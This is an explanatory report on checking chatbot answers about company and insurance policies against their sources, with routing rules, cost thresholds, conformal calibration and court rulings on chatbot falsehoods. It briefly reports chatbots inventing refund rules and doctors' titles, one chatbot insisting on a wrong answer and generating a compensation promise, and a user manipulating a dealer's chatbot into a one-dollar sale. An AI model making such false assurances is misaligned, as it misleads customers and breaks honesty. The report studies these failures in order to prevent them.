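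A proper test of coverage answers would use real members' questions and the plan documents, amendments and insurer's criteria in force on the date of each question. Coverage specialists would write the correct answers and compare them with later claims and appeals. Some questions would omit a necessary fact, and the correct response would be to ask for it. Human advisers would answer the same questions as a comparison. The results would report wrong approvals separately from false alarms. A vendor's own accuracy figure is a poor substitute for such a test, and one vendor's accuracy claims led to a settlement with Texas.

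### When a fact about the patient is missing

A statement can match its source exactly and still be wrong for the person asking. "The usual dose is one tablet a day" may match a drug's label, but a patient with poor kidney function may need a lower dose or a different drug. *Entity-centric evaluation of large language model responses for medical question-answering tasks* points out that in diagnosis, an overlooked detail such as another illness or how long a symptom has lasted can change the right conclusion.

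A student health plan that Kant and colleagues used in a later test provides a good example. One clause sets conditions for using a woman's own eggs in fertility treatment. They depend on a blood test for FSH, a hormone that helps doctors estimate how the ovaries will respond:

- From age 39, she needs a test from the past six months.
- Under 40, her most recent result must be below 19.
- From age 40, all her prior results must be below 19.

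Suppose a woman tells the chatbot that her latest FSH result, from eight months ago, was 12 and an earlier one was 21. She asks whether she meets the FSH condition, and the chatbot answers, "Yes, because your latest result is below 19." The answer reflects one of the plan's rules, but whether it is true depends on her age, which she has not given.

| Age | Does she meet the FSH condition? |
|---|---|
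| 38 | Yes |
| 39 | Not yet, because she needs a newer test |
| 41 | No, because an earlier result was above the limit |

A check that can return only "supported" or "unsupported" would lose the most useful information here. It should instead return:

- **Verdict:** depends on a missing fact
- **Known facts:** latest result 12, eight months ago; earlier result 21
- **Missing fact:** age
- **Outcomes:** yes under 39; new test needed at 39; no from 40
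- **Question for the patient:** "How old are you?"

To produce this result, the system lists the conditions in the clause, fills in the known facts, and tries the possible values of the missing ones. If the answer holds for every value, the missing fact does not matter. For example, if the woman's only test were from last month, with a result of 12, she would meet the condition at any age. If the outcome changes, the missing fact is the one to ask about. A formal policy model makes this easier because a Satisfiable verdict includes an example of each outcome.

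The system should distinguish missing facts from unclear rules. The clause requires a woman of 40 or over to have low results in "all prior tests", but Kant and colleagues interpret this as all tests taken since she turned 40. Suppose instead that the woman is 41, got the result of 21 when she was 38 and got a new result of 12 last month. She meets the condition under Kant and colleagues' reading but not under the literal one. Asking her for more information won't settle which reading applies, so the insurer has to decide.

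A clinic can often find the missing fact in the patient's record without asking. The check then has to cover the fact's date as well as its value. A date of birth always gives the current age, but a kidney test from two years ago may no longer be a safe basis for a dose. In that case, the check should report that a current test result is missing.

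## Deciding what reaches the user

Once a check has returned a verdict or a score, the deployer's software can do more with the draft answer than send or block it.

| What the check found | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| The governing source supports every claim | Send the answer |
| The source is clear, but the answer contradicts it or omits a condition | Revise the answer and check it again |
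| The source is clear, but revised answers keep failing | Send only a quotation from the source, with a link |
| A fact about the customer is missing | Ask for it |
| The question is outside the service's scope | Refuse, and tell the customer where to ask |
| Sources conflict, the rule is unclear, or a mistake would be very costly | Hand over to a person |

Revision needs a limit, because every attempt gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. In tests by An and colleagues, answers that lacked a condition and eventually passed the logic check needed 1.45 rounds of revision on average, and answers that contradicted the policy needed 2.40. A limit of two or three rounds would probably keep most of the benefit.

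A quotation from the policy can't contain an invented rule, but the customer has to work out how the policy applies, and the quotation has to include the exceptions. A bereaved customer who reads "within 90 days" without the sentence about travel is no better off than with the model's wrong answer.

A refusal can also cause problems, because the customer may guess or give up. Customers should therefore be able to ask a person. Singapore's government describes its new chatbot as no replacement for helplines or officers, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026). When the system hands a customer over to a person, it should pass on the conversation, the claim that failed and the governing clause, so that the customer doesn't have to start again.

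### When an answer is worth sending

Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *L* the expected loss if it is, and *c* the cost of a handover. The system should send the answer if

*p* × *L* < *c*

If *L* is $650 and *c* is $5, the limit on *p* is 5/650, or about 0.77%. That is one wrong answer in 130.

Here *p* is the chance that an answer is wrong even though it passed the check. A judge's score of 0.95 doesn't mean that *p* is 5%, so people convert scores into probabilities by labeling a sample of past answers and counting the errors in each score range. If 6 of 1,000 answers scoring above 0.95 were wrong, *p* is about 0.6% for that range.

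The loss depends on what customers do with a false answer. A simple formula is

*L* = *r* × (*H* + *q* × *K*)

where *r* is the chance that the customer relies on the answer, *H* the customer's loss, *q* the chance that a customer who relied on it makes a claim, and *K* the extra cost of dealing with that claim. The figures below are invented, with *H* at $800 and *K* at $5,000.

| Situation | Expected loss | Limit on *p* |
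|---|---|---|
| Half of customers rely on the answer, and a tenth of those claim | $650 | 0.77% |
| Only a quarter rely on it | $325 | 1.54% |
| Half rely on it, and half of those claim | $1,650 | 0.30% |
| As in the first row, but the deployer ignores losses that nobody claims for | $290 | 1.72% |

In the last row, the deployer tolerates more than twice as many errors because most of the people it misleads never complain. It can avoid this by counting each customer's loss whether or not the customer makes a claim.

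It is hard to make users rely less on a chatbot by warning them. *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some users overestimated the chatbot's accuracy because they trusted the GOV.UK brand. After the team began explaining hallucinations before the first chat, just under 80% of research participants understood that answers could be wrong. Even people who understand the risk may still act on an answer.

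The rule assumes the person who takes over always gives the right answer. If staff are wrong with probability *h*, the rule becomes (*p* − *h*) × *L* < *c*. With a 1% staff error rate, the limit in the first row rises from 0.77% to 1.77%. The cost of a handover also rises when staff are busy and customers have to wait.

### A day of 10,000 answers

Suppose a chatbot drafts 10,000 policy answers a day and 5% of them are wrong. The table applies the error rates from An and colleagues' test on UK government policy pages. The lenient judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a published prompt to assess each answer as a whole. The system hands over every answer that fails. Each handover costs $5, and each wrong answer the system sends costs $650.

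| Check | Wrong answers sent | Correct answers sent | Handovers | Wrong share of answers sent | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict logic checker | 9 | 1,416 | 8,575 | 0.63% | $48,725 |
| One judge with extended thinking | 44 | 5,225 | 4,731 | 0.84% | $52,255 |
| Lenient judge | 246 | 8,322 | 1,432 | 2.87% | $167,060 |
| None, with a person answering everything | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | – | $50,000 |

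Only the strict checker keeps errors below the 0.77% limit, and it saves just $1,275 a day compared with having no chatbot. The judge with extended thinking costs slightly more than having no chatbot, although it answers more than half of the questions.

The best check depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Of these three, the lenient judge is cheapest when a wrong answer costs less than about $80, the judge with extended thinking from there to about $550, and the strict checker from there to about $790. Above that, a person should answer everything. A deployer can therefore use a lenient check for questions about opening hours and a strict one for questions about refunds.

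Reducing errors in the drafts also helps. If only 2.5% of them were wrong, the judge with extended thinking would send about 22 wrong answers and 5,363 correct ones. Wrong answers would make up 0.41% of those sent, well within the limit.

These rates may not transfer to another deployer's policies or its chatbot's errors. The strict checker's result is especially uncertain because it is based on only 10 wrong approvals. If its true wrong-approval rate were 3% instead of 1.8%, it would send 15 wrong answers a day, or 1.05% of the answers it sent, and would no longer meet the limit. A deployer should measure the rates on its own traffic before choosing a check.

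### Setting a threshold by conformal calibration

Conformal calibration uses labelled examples to choose a score threshold that keeps errors below a chosen rate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied it to the separate claims in an answer:

1. People label every claim in *n* past answers as true or false, and a scoring method gives each claim a score.
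2. For each answer, the program finds the lowest threshold that removes all the false claims.
3. It sorts these *n* thresholds from lowest to highest and picks the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable error rate.
4. In each new answer, it removes the claims that score below this threshold.

With 99 labelled answers and an α of 5%, the program picks the 95th threshold. This guarantees at least a 95% probability that all the remaining claims in a new answer are true.

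The guarantee requires the new answer to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning their order of arrival makes no difference to the statistics. The threshold that the new answer needs is then equally likely to hold any rank among all 100. It has a 95% chance of being among the 95 lowest, in which case the chosen threshold is high enough to remove the answer's false claims.

With *n* labelled answers, α can't be lower than 1/(*n* + 1), so an α of 0.77% needs at least 129. With exactly 129, the program has to pick the highest threshold, so one unusual example could block nearly every future answer.

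Conformal calibration also counts an empty answer as correct, so α is not the *p* in the cost rule. If α is 0.77% and the system sends only 15% of its answers, as many as 5% of those it sends could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee is also an average over all questions, so answers about bereavement fares could be wrong far more often than answers about baggage.

Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 of GPT-4's answers in each of three datasets. In the biography dataset, their method raised the share of answers with no false claims from about 25% to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. When they repeatedly split the 50 answers into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing, the share of fully correct answers varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A deployer with so few examples could miss its target by a wide margin.

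Removing individual claims from a policy answer is risky. If the filter keeps "you can get the reduced fare" but removes "you must apply before you travel", the remaining text misleads the customer. Scoring the whole answer and withholding it if any claim fails would be safer. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) proposes a different method that favours complete answers with high scores and allows the system to abstain. This method kept answers more useful than filtering did, especially where claims depended on one another.

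A policy change breaks the exchangeability assumption. Suppose the airline shortens its deadline from 90 days to 60. Answers labelled correct under the old deadline are now wrong, and a model that learned that deadline may make errors that were not in the labelled set. The deployer has to relabel the affected examples and calibrate again. A new model, a new prompt or a rush of unusual questions can also break the assumption.

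Chen, Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (March 2026), testing the method on biographies, mathematics problems and general questions. They gave the models suitable reference texts directly, so the results don't include search errors.

At high accuracy targets, the filter often removed so much that the answer was empty or useless. Calibration could also fail when the examples came from a different model. The researchers used 50 of Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled GPT-4 answers to set thresholds for Qwen3-4B's answers, and accuracy could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. Some scoring methods still met the target but removed many more true claims.

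In another test, the researchers replaced 10% to 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones. Accuracy fell sharply as the share of false claims grew. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored accuracy to the target but left many more answers empty. A deployer can't know in advance how many false claims a policy change will cause, so it would do better to hand over questions about the changed rule until it has new labels.

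In the study, small entailment models did as well as or better than language models that rated each claim, and they used much less computation. Chen and colleagues report a saving of more than a hundredfold, although their estimates for a single pass by each model imply about 29-fold compared with gpt-oss-20b. When they used a language model, asking for a numerical score worked better than asking for yes or no, and averaging several scores helped. Asking it to reason step by step brought no reliable gain.

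### Fixed answers and keyword filters

For common questions where a mistake would be expensive, staff can write the answer in advance. The model only chooses which approved text fits the question, so it can't invent a rule or drop a condition, but it can still choose the wrong text. If a customer who has already flown asks about the reduced fare, an approved answer explaining how to fill in the form would be accurate but misleading. Each text also needs an owner and a review date, because approved answers become outdated.

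A keyword filter blocks answers that contain listed words, such as "guaranteed" or a professional title that nobody at the company holds. A company can add one quickly after an incident, as a German clinic did after a complaint. But a filter for "refund" misses "you will get your money back" and blocks the correct answer "we cannot give a refund". Filters work best for words that should never appear, and the company still needs to check answers against the actual rule.

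### Checking before the text appears

Many chatbots stream their answers, displaying the text as the model writes it. A check on the complete answer then comes too late, because the customer may already have read a false promise. The system has to hold the text until the check is finished.

Checking and displaying an answer one sentence at a time would shorten the wait, but a statement may appear before the condition that limits it. A user could read "You can claim the reduced fare" several seconds before "but only if you have not travelled". It is safer to show a progress message, or a link to the relevant policy page, until the whole answer has passed the check.

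GOV.UK Chat took 10.7 seconds on average to respond in its pilots, according to Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*. Most users found this acceptable, but satisfaction rose when testers simulated faster answers. The Government Digital Service (GDS) is considering streaming answers, which would require redesigning some of the safety checks.

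Revision adds to the delay. Amazon's logic checker takes 5 to 15 seconds, so checking an answer and two revisions of it would take 15 to 45 seconds, plus the time to write the revisions. A customer might wait that long for an answer about a $650 refund but won't for one about opening hours.

### What to record

For each answer, the system should keep:

- the question and the earlier conversation
- the draft and the text that the customer saw
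- the source passages, with their version and effective dates
- the versions of the model, the prompt and the checker
- the verdict on each claim, the score and the threshold
- the action taken, and the name of anyone who reviewed it

Logging the source version used for each answer makes mistakes easier to correct. If a clinic enters an insurer's rule change three days late, staff can search for the answers from those days that relied on the old version and contact the patients who received them. Without the version in the log, they would have to read three days of conversations. The log will contain health or financial details, so the deployer should restrict who can read it and decide how long to keep it.

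### Testing before launch and after each change

Testing should begin with the obvious questions. New York City's chatbot wrongly answered questions about whether landlords must accept housing vouchers and whether employers can take workers' tips. Staff who deal with the public can list the questions they hear most often and those where a mistake would do the most harm. A wrong answer to any of these is reason enough to delay the launch.

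A low error rate is much harder to demonstrate. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. So after 300 tests without an error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. A single error in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

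To show that the error rate is below the 0.77% limit, a deployer needs about 390 independent answers without a mistake. Only answers that pass the checker count toward this total. The strict logic checker in the example passes about 14% of drafts, so the test would need roughly 2,740 questions. The questions have to be a random sample of what customers ask, and ten rewordings of one question don't count as ten independent tests.

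The deployer should test a changed rule before the chatbot answers questions about it again. If the airline cuts its deadline from 90 days to 60, the tests should include claims on days 60, 61 and 90, for tickets issued before and after the change. Staff also have to update any fixed answers, formal rules and labelled examples that contain the old deadline.

The first pilot of GOV.UK Chat used a web version, and 641 people later tried the chatbot in a test version of the GOV.UK app. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the team assessed answers on six criteria, including whether they strictly followed the retrieved guidance, and reviewed conversation logs for failures. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) reports that the chatbot became available in the app on 26 March 2026 without publicity, which let the team watch real use before announcing it in May. A quiet launch limits how many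 people see a mistake, but those people are real users, so a team should test the obvious questions before launch.

### Systems sold as "zero hallucination"

Some vendors combine several of these safeguards and advertise the result as free of hallucinations. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design, HALO, from the software company FlowX.AI. Its six layers are answers based on approved documents, fixed workflows, several checks on each answer, abstention when support is weak, full logs, and continuous monitoring.

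These are sensible safeguards, and the paper acknowledges that some errors will still reach users. It applies "zero hallucination" to the system rather than the model. In its invented example of an insurer, the hallucination rate falls from 28% to 8%. "Zero" is therefore an aim, and a buyer who reads only the title would expect too much.

According to the paper, the share of errors that gets through all the layers is the product of the shares each layer misses. As with a panel of LLM judges, this is true only if the layers fail independently.

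Language models often fail together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs that people disagreed on, so judges may do better on a clear refund rule.

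Models also tend to make the same mistakes on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Better models won't necessarily solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among those from the same developer.

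HALO adds checks that don't use a language model, such as matching figures to the source text, to reduce the overlap. Răduță and colleagues tested a simplified version on 2,700 answers from RAGTruth. It scored an F1 of 0.556, but flagging every answer would have scored about 0.52. Withholding the half of the answers with the weakest support reduced the share containing hallucinations from 34.9% to 24.0%.

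The paper reports a much better F1 of 0.776 for text written from structured records, the kind of task HALO is meant for. However, its published rates imply that about 64% of those 900 answers contained hallucinations and that the check flagged roughly 840 of them. Flagging all 900 would have given an F1 of 0.78.

Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a judge, ranked answers by risk much better than text matching did, with an AUROC of 0.846 compared with 0.640. Averaging the judge's scores with the matching scores gave a slightly lower AUROC of 0.841. Răduță and colleagues conclude that averaging is the wrong way to combine checks and suggest, among other options, withholding an answer if either check flags it. Like requiring every judge to approve an answer, this catches more errors but also raises more false alarms.

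The experiment covered only two of the six layers, so it doesn't show how many errors would get past the complete system. HALO's procedure for testing changes is still useful. A new version must do significantly better on a set of reference cases before it handles a small share of live traffic, such as 10%. The system withdraws it automatically if quality falls. The insurer example uses 50 reference cases, and by the rule of three, even a perfect score on them would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%.

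Layers can also fail together because they all rely on the same outdated document, and adding another judge won't help. A buyer should therefore ask the vendor how it keeps sources current, what share of the answers the complete system sent were wrong, and what share of correct answers it withheld.

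## How courts have treated false statements by chatbots

When a chatbot's false statement gets past the checks, the person who relied on it, someone it described, or a consumer association may sue. Some of these lawsuits succeed only if the company was careless, while others can succeed just because the statement was false. How much it helps the company to have run a check depends mostly on which kind of lawsuit it faces.

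### The refund rule Air Canada did not have

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The website's chatbot wrongly said that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. Its answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought a ticket that day and a return ticket five days later, then applied for the reduced fare, which Air Canada refused.

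Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims body in British Columbia and won. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

1. **A duty of care.** Air Canada owed Moffatt this duty because it was selling a service to a consumer.
2. **An untrue or misleading statement.** The chatbot's answer contradicted the bereavement page, and an Air Canada employee had admitted by email that its words were misleading.
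3. **Negligence.** Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline pointed to the correct page, but did not explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot or check one against the other.
4. **Reasonable reliance.** Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong.
5. **A resulting loss.** Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at the full fare.

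Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". California has since barred a similar defence by statute, in AB 316. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but did not submit them, so the case did not settle whether a contract term could have protected it.

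Rivers set the damages at the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare. An Air Canada agent had told Moffatt by phone that this fare was about C$380 each way, and Rivers used that figure because the airline offered no other.

| | Vancouver to Toronto | Toronto to Vancouver |
|---|---|---|
| Fare paid | C$695.00 | C$681.00 |
| Fixed charges | C$62.12 | C$67.12 |
| Tax | C$37.86 | C$97.26 |
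| Total paid | C$794.98 | C$845.38 |
| Total at the reduced fare, according to the tribunal | C$474.23 | C$505.25 |

Rivers subtracted C$979.48 from C$1,630.36 and awarded C$650.88 in damages. Interest of C$36.14 and tribunal fees of C$125 brought the order to C$812.02. The calculation contains two C$10 errors, both to Moffatt's disadvantage. The tickets together cost C$1,640.36, and the first would have cost C$464.23 at the reduced fare, so the amount subtracted should have been C$969.48 and the damages C$670.88.

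*Moffatt* does not establish that a language model made anything up, though people often cite it as a case about AI hallucination. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee may well have written the false answer in advance. The technology made no difference to Rivers, because the airline was responsible for everything on its website. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees this case and a later German one as early signs that judges will treat chatbot statements like any other website content.

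### Why a German clinic was responsible for its chatbot

The German case did involve an AI chatbot, which Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, used on its website to answer patients' questions and book appointments. Its two managing directors, known in the media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, are doctors but have no specialist qualification. On 3 April 2025, the chatbot said they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. In two more answers, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and in "aesthetic treatments", titles that do not exist in Germany. It ended each answer by offering an appointment.

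A consumer association demanded €260 in costs and a signed promise to stop, with a penalty for breaking it. The clinic switched the chatbot off at once. It then added a prompt instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word "Facharzt" (specialist doctor), and a filter to keep that word out of the answers. The clinic admitted that the statements were false but refused to sign or pay, so the association sued.

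According to the clinic, a contractor had trained the chatbot only on the clinic's own website texts and FAQs, stored in a database. The association did not accept this without proof, but nobody disputed that those texts contained no false statement about the directors' qualifications. The website described other doctors at the clinic, some of whom had since left, as specialists. The model may have transferred their titles to the directors, but the court did not establish the cause.

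The clinic argued that the answers were not its own conduct, because the chatbot worked autonomously and nobody controlled each reply. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected this argument on 12 May 2026. German unfair competition law prohibits misleading commercial conduct, which can include conduct through software. The court relied on a 2021 decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice about a program that assembled contracts from customers' answers. The Federal Court of Justice had treated those contracts as the work of the company behind the program, although no human decided on each one.

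The Hamm judges treated the chatbot as a tool because the clinic had chosen to use it and could set limits on what it answered. Its misleading answers were therefore the clinic's own breach of the law, as Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains. The judges reached this conclusion even though they accepted that the contract program used text written by people and that outsiders cannot trace how a chatbot arrives at an answer.

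The clinic had easily stopped the false answers by changing the prompt and adding a keyword filter. The court took this as proof that the clinic controlled the chatbot. The fixes also weakened the clinic's argument that it had no reason to prevent the error before anyone complained.

The court held that this argument was irrelevant, because it relied on rules about preventing other people's breaches, but answered it anyway. People considering cosmetic procedures obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and the clinic knew this, since it advertised its other doctors' specialist titles. Strict standards also apply to health businesses. The clinic should therefore have expected the question, and the possibility of a hallucinated answer, before launching the chatbot. The fix was easy afterwards, so the clinic could reasonably have been expected to make it beforehand. The clinic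 was also responsible for its contractor's work.

The judges considered the questions in this case neutral and left open whether a company is liable when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question. Policy questions are often harder to classify. For example, a customer who has already flown and asks which form to use assumes a false rule but is not trying to trick anyone. A court would probably treat that customer differently from the man who, in 2023, manipulated a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell him a car for a dollar.

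The court ordered the clinic to stop using the three titles for its directors and to pay the €260 and the legal costs. Each culpable breach of the order can lead to a fine of up to €250,000. No patient had to prove a loss. The court also gave the clinic permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not final as of June 2026.

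The German case concerned a doctor's title, which is a fact about a person rather than a policy statement. The court's reasoning should still apply to an invented refund rule, because the same statute also covers misleading information about prices and consumers' rights.

### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, usually describe businesses other than Google's. In January 2026, a search for a German publisher's name with the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam), which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an overview that began with "Yes". It accused the publisher of luring customers into subscriptions and often changing its name, and linked it to unrelated companies.

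The publisher and one of its subsidiaries sought an interim injunction, a temporary order that a court can grant before a full trial. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, granted most of it on 28 May. None of the pages linked in the overviews connected the publisher with those companies. The first source listed, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publisher. Comparing each claim with its cited page would have exposed the error.

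Under the German rules the court applied, someone who directly infringes another's rights can be ordered to stop, even if they were not at fault. The case therefore depended on whether the overview was Google's own statement. The court decided that it was, because the overview had its own wording and structure and contained assertions found in none of the sources. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, notes that the judges distinguished such summaries from standard search results. A search engine usually has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation, but Google could not rely on that protection here.

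The law firm SKW Schwarz says the principle treats the provider as if it had written the content itself. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

Google argued that users know AI makes mistakes and can follow the links to check. The court compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which can make a publisher liable even if the article corrects it. The overview made complete sense on its own and gave readers no reason to doubt it. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

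The judges also reasoned that although a search engine cannot verify everything on the web, Google could compare its own overview with the source pages without contacting their owners. The court suggested that a duty to do this might arise only after a complaint, but did not need to decide, because the publisher had complained by email and through Google's online form and Google still had not made the comparison. Google also did not show that it or its AI had checked several of the damaging statements at all.

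By the time of the hearing, the overview had changed. The court still granted the injunction because Google had not signed a binding promise to stop and could not rule out that the old text would return.

A customer who received false information about a refund could not use this legal basis, because it protects the reputation of the business described. But an airline could more easily make the comparison that the court expected of Google, because it would be checking statements against a policy it wrote itself.

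German courts do not always grant such requests. On 1 June 2026, LG Berlin II (2026) refused a perfume company an interim injunction over AI-generated content about imitations of its scents. The case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so it does not directly contradict the Munich ruling.

### When warnings and safeguards helped

A Chinese court cleared a provider partly because it had warned users and tried to make its answers accurate. In June 2025, a man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university. The chatbot described a campus incorrectly, kept stating that the description was correct when Liang objected, and generated a promise of 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information was wrong. After Liang supplied the university's official admissions information, the chatbot's response acknowledged the mistake and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet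 Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

The full judgment was not public as of February 2026, but two detailed accounts explain the reasoning. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (Song and Wu, 2026) reports that the court held the promise did not bind the provider. The court reasoned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a commitment of its own. The provider had not used the chatbot to communicate such a promise or shown willingness to be bound by what the chatbot wrote. The court also found that users could not yet reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise.

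Liang also sought damages for being misled. The court treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, which meant that Liang had to show fault. Providers have three duties under its reasoning:

- They must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits.
- They must warn users clearly that answers may be wrong, with specific warnings where major interests are at stake.
- They must use the technical measures that are standard in the industry to improve accuracy, such as RAG.

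The court found no fault because the provider had displayed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and had used RAG and other measures. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) reports that the court did not expect a general-purpose provider to check the accuracy of every answer, because its users can ask about anything. Services in fields such as healthcare and psychological counselling must meet higher standards.

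Liang would have lost even if the provider had been careless. There was no evidence of a missed application or extra costs, and the court found that the false information had not materially affected Liang's decisions. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

The compensation promise was an invented policy of the provider itself, which makes this case closer to the Cursor incident than it first appears. The court's reasons for rejecting the promise would be much less convincing if the defendant were an airline that had set up a chatbot to explain refunds. The airline would have chosen the chatbot to communicate its rules, it could predict the main questions, and customers would have good reason to believe the answers.

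In 2023, a US journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely answered that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. The journalist soon found that this was untrue and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in *Walters v. OpenAI* (May 2025) a Georgia trial court ruled for the company without a trial.

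The court gave several independent reasons for ruling in OpenAI's favor. A reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact, given OpenAI's warnings and the circumstances of the conversation. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, because the company had worked to reduce errors and warned users about those that remained. Knowing that a model can make mistakes was not enough to make OpenAI liable, since that standard would make every provider liable for every false answer. Walters had also suffered no financial loss.

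Like the Munich case, *Walters* concerned a false statement about someone other than the user. The only known reader was a journalist who had the real court documents and doubted the answer. A customer who asks an airline's chatbot about the airline's refund rule is much more likely to believe the answer and to spend money because of it.

### How US law would treat a false policy statement

A US customer who received the same promise as Moffatt could try several legal arguments, including apparent authority. A company can be bound by a promise someone makes on its behalf if the company gave the customer reason to believe that person was authorized to make it. An airline arguably does this when it labels a chatbot "customer support" and lets it answer refund questions. A chatbot's own assurance that it can approve refunds would not be enough, because the customer's belief has to come from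 something the company did.

The doctrine was developed for people, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as tools rather than agents. This may not help the company much, because if the chatbot is only a tool, its message is more likely to count as the company's own, as it did in Hamm. Nearly every US state also has a law that allows automated systems to form contracts without human review. The customer would still have to show that the exchange met the ordinary requirements of a contract and that believing the promise was reasonable, which it probably wouldn't be if the chatbot offered a car for a dollar.

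Customers can also argue negligent misrepresentation. The general US rule, which resembles the one in *Moffatt*, applies when a company gives false information without reasonable care and a customer justifiably relies on it and loses money. States apply the rule differently. Illinois, for example, generally limits it to businesses that supply information to guide others in their dealings with third parties, which may exclude an airline explaining its own fares.

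Whether a false answer causes any loss can depend on when the customer asks. Moffatt asked before buying the tickets, so the false answer influenced the purchase. A customer who asks after the trip has already paid the full fare, so if the chatbot wrongly promises a refund, the customer may waste time on the form but usually loses little else by believing it. A contract claim would also be difficult, because the customer gave nothing in return for the new promise.

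Consumer protection law covers false statements more broadly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to their decision, without proving intent. Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act, but state laws let them bring similar cases. Some states require them to prove a loss or reliance, and some let courts multiply the damages.

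People misled by public bodies may have fewer options. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder lost six months of disability benefits after a federal employee gave him outdated advice about how much he could earn. The US Supreme Court ruled that wrong advice could not entitle him to money Congress had not authorised. A federal benefits chatbot would raise the same problem. State and city rules vary, but a user of New York City's chatbot could not have assumed that its false answers would bind the city.

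Current US lawsuits mostly concern other kinds of harm:

- **Defamation.** In July 2026, Google failed to end a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false AI-generated statements, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling means that Google has to defend the case, not that it is liable.
- **Medical advice.** A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that the advice often came with spiritual guidance.
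- **Legal advice.** In March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois. It alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence by helping a former claimant try to reopen a settled case, which cost the insurer money in legal fees.

The legal advice suit is unusual because the plaintiff did not receive the advice. If the theory succeeds, a company whose chatbot gives bad legal advice could be sued by the user's opponents as well as by the user. But these suits target the company that built the model. A bank or clinic that explains its own rules with a chatbot has fewer questions to prepare for and better access to the right answers, so a defence that works for OpenAI may not work for the bank or clinic.

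### The decided cases compared

| Case | Legal basis | Does fault matter? | Effect of warnings | Remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Negligent misrepresentation | Yes | A link to the correct page did not help | C$812.02 | Decided in February 2024 |
| Hamm, Aesthetify | Misleading commercial conduct | No | Users' awareness of AI errors did not help | Injunction and €260 | Not final as of June 2026 |
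| Munich, Google | Protection of a business's reputation | No | Links and users' awareness did not help | Interim injunction | Interim ruling of May 2026 |
| Hangzhou, chatbot provider | Negligence under the Civil Code | Yes | Helped to show reasonable care | None | Final |
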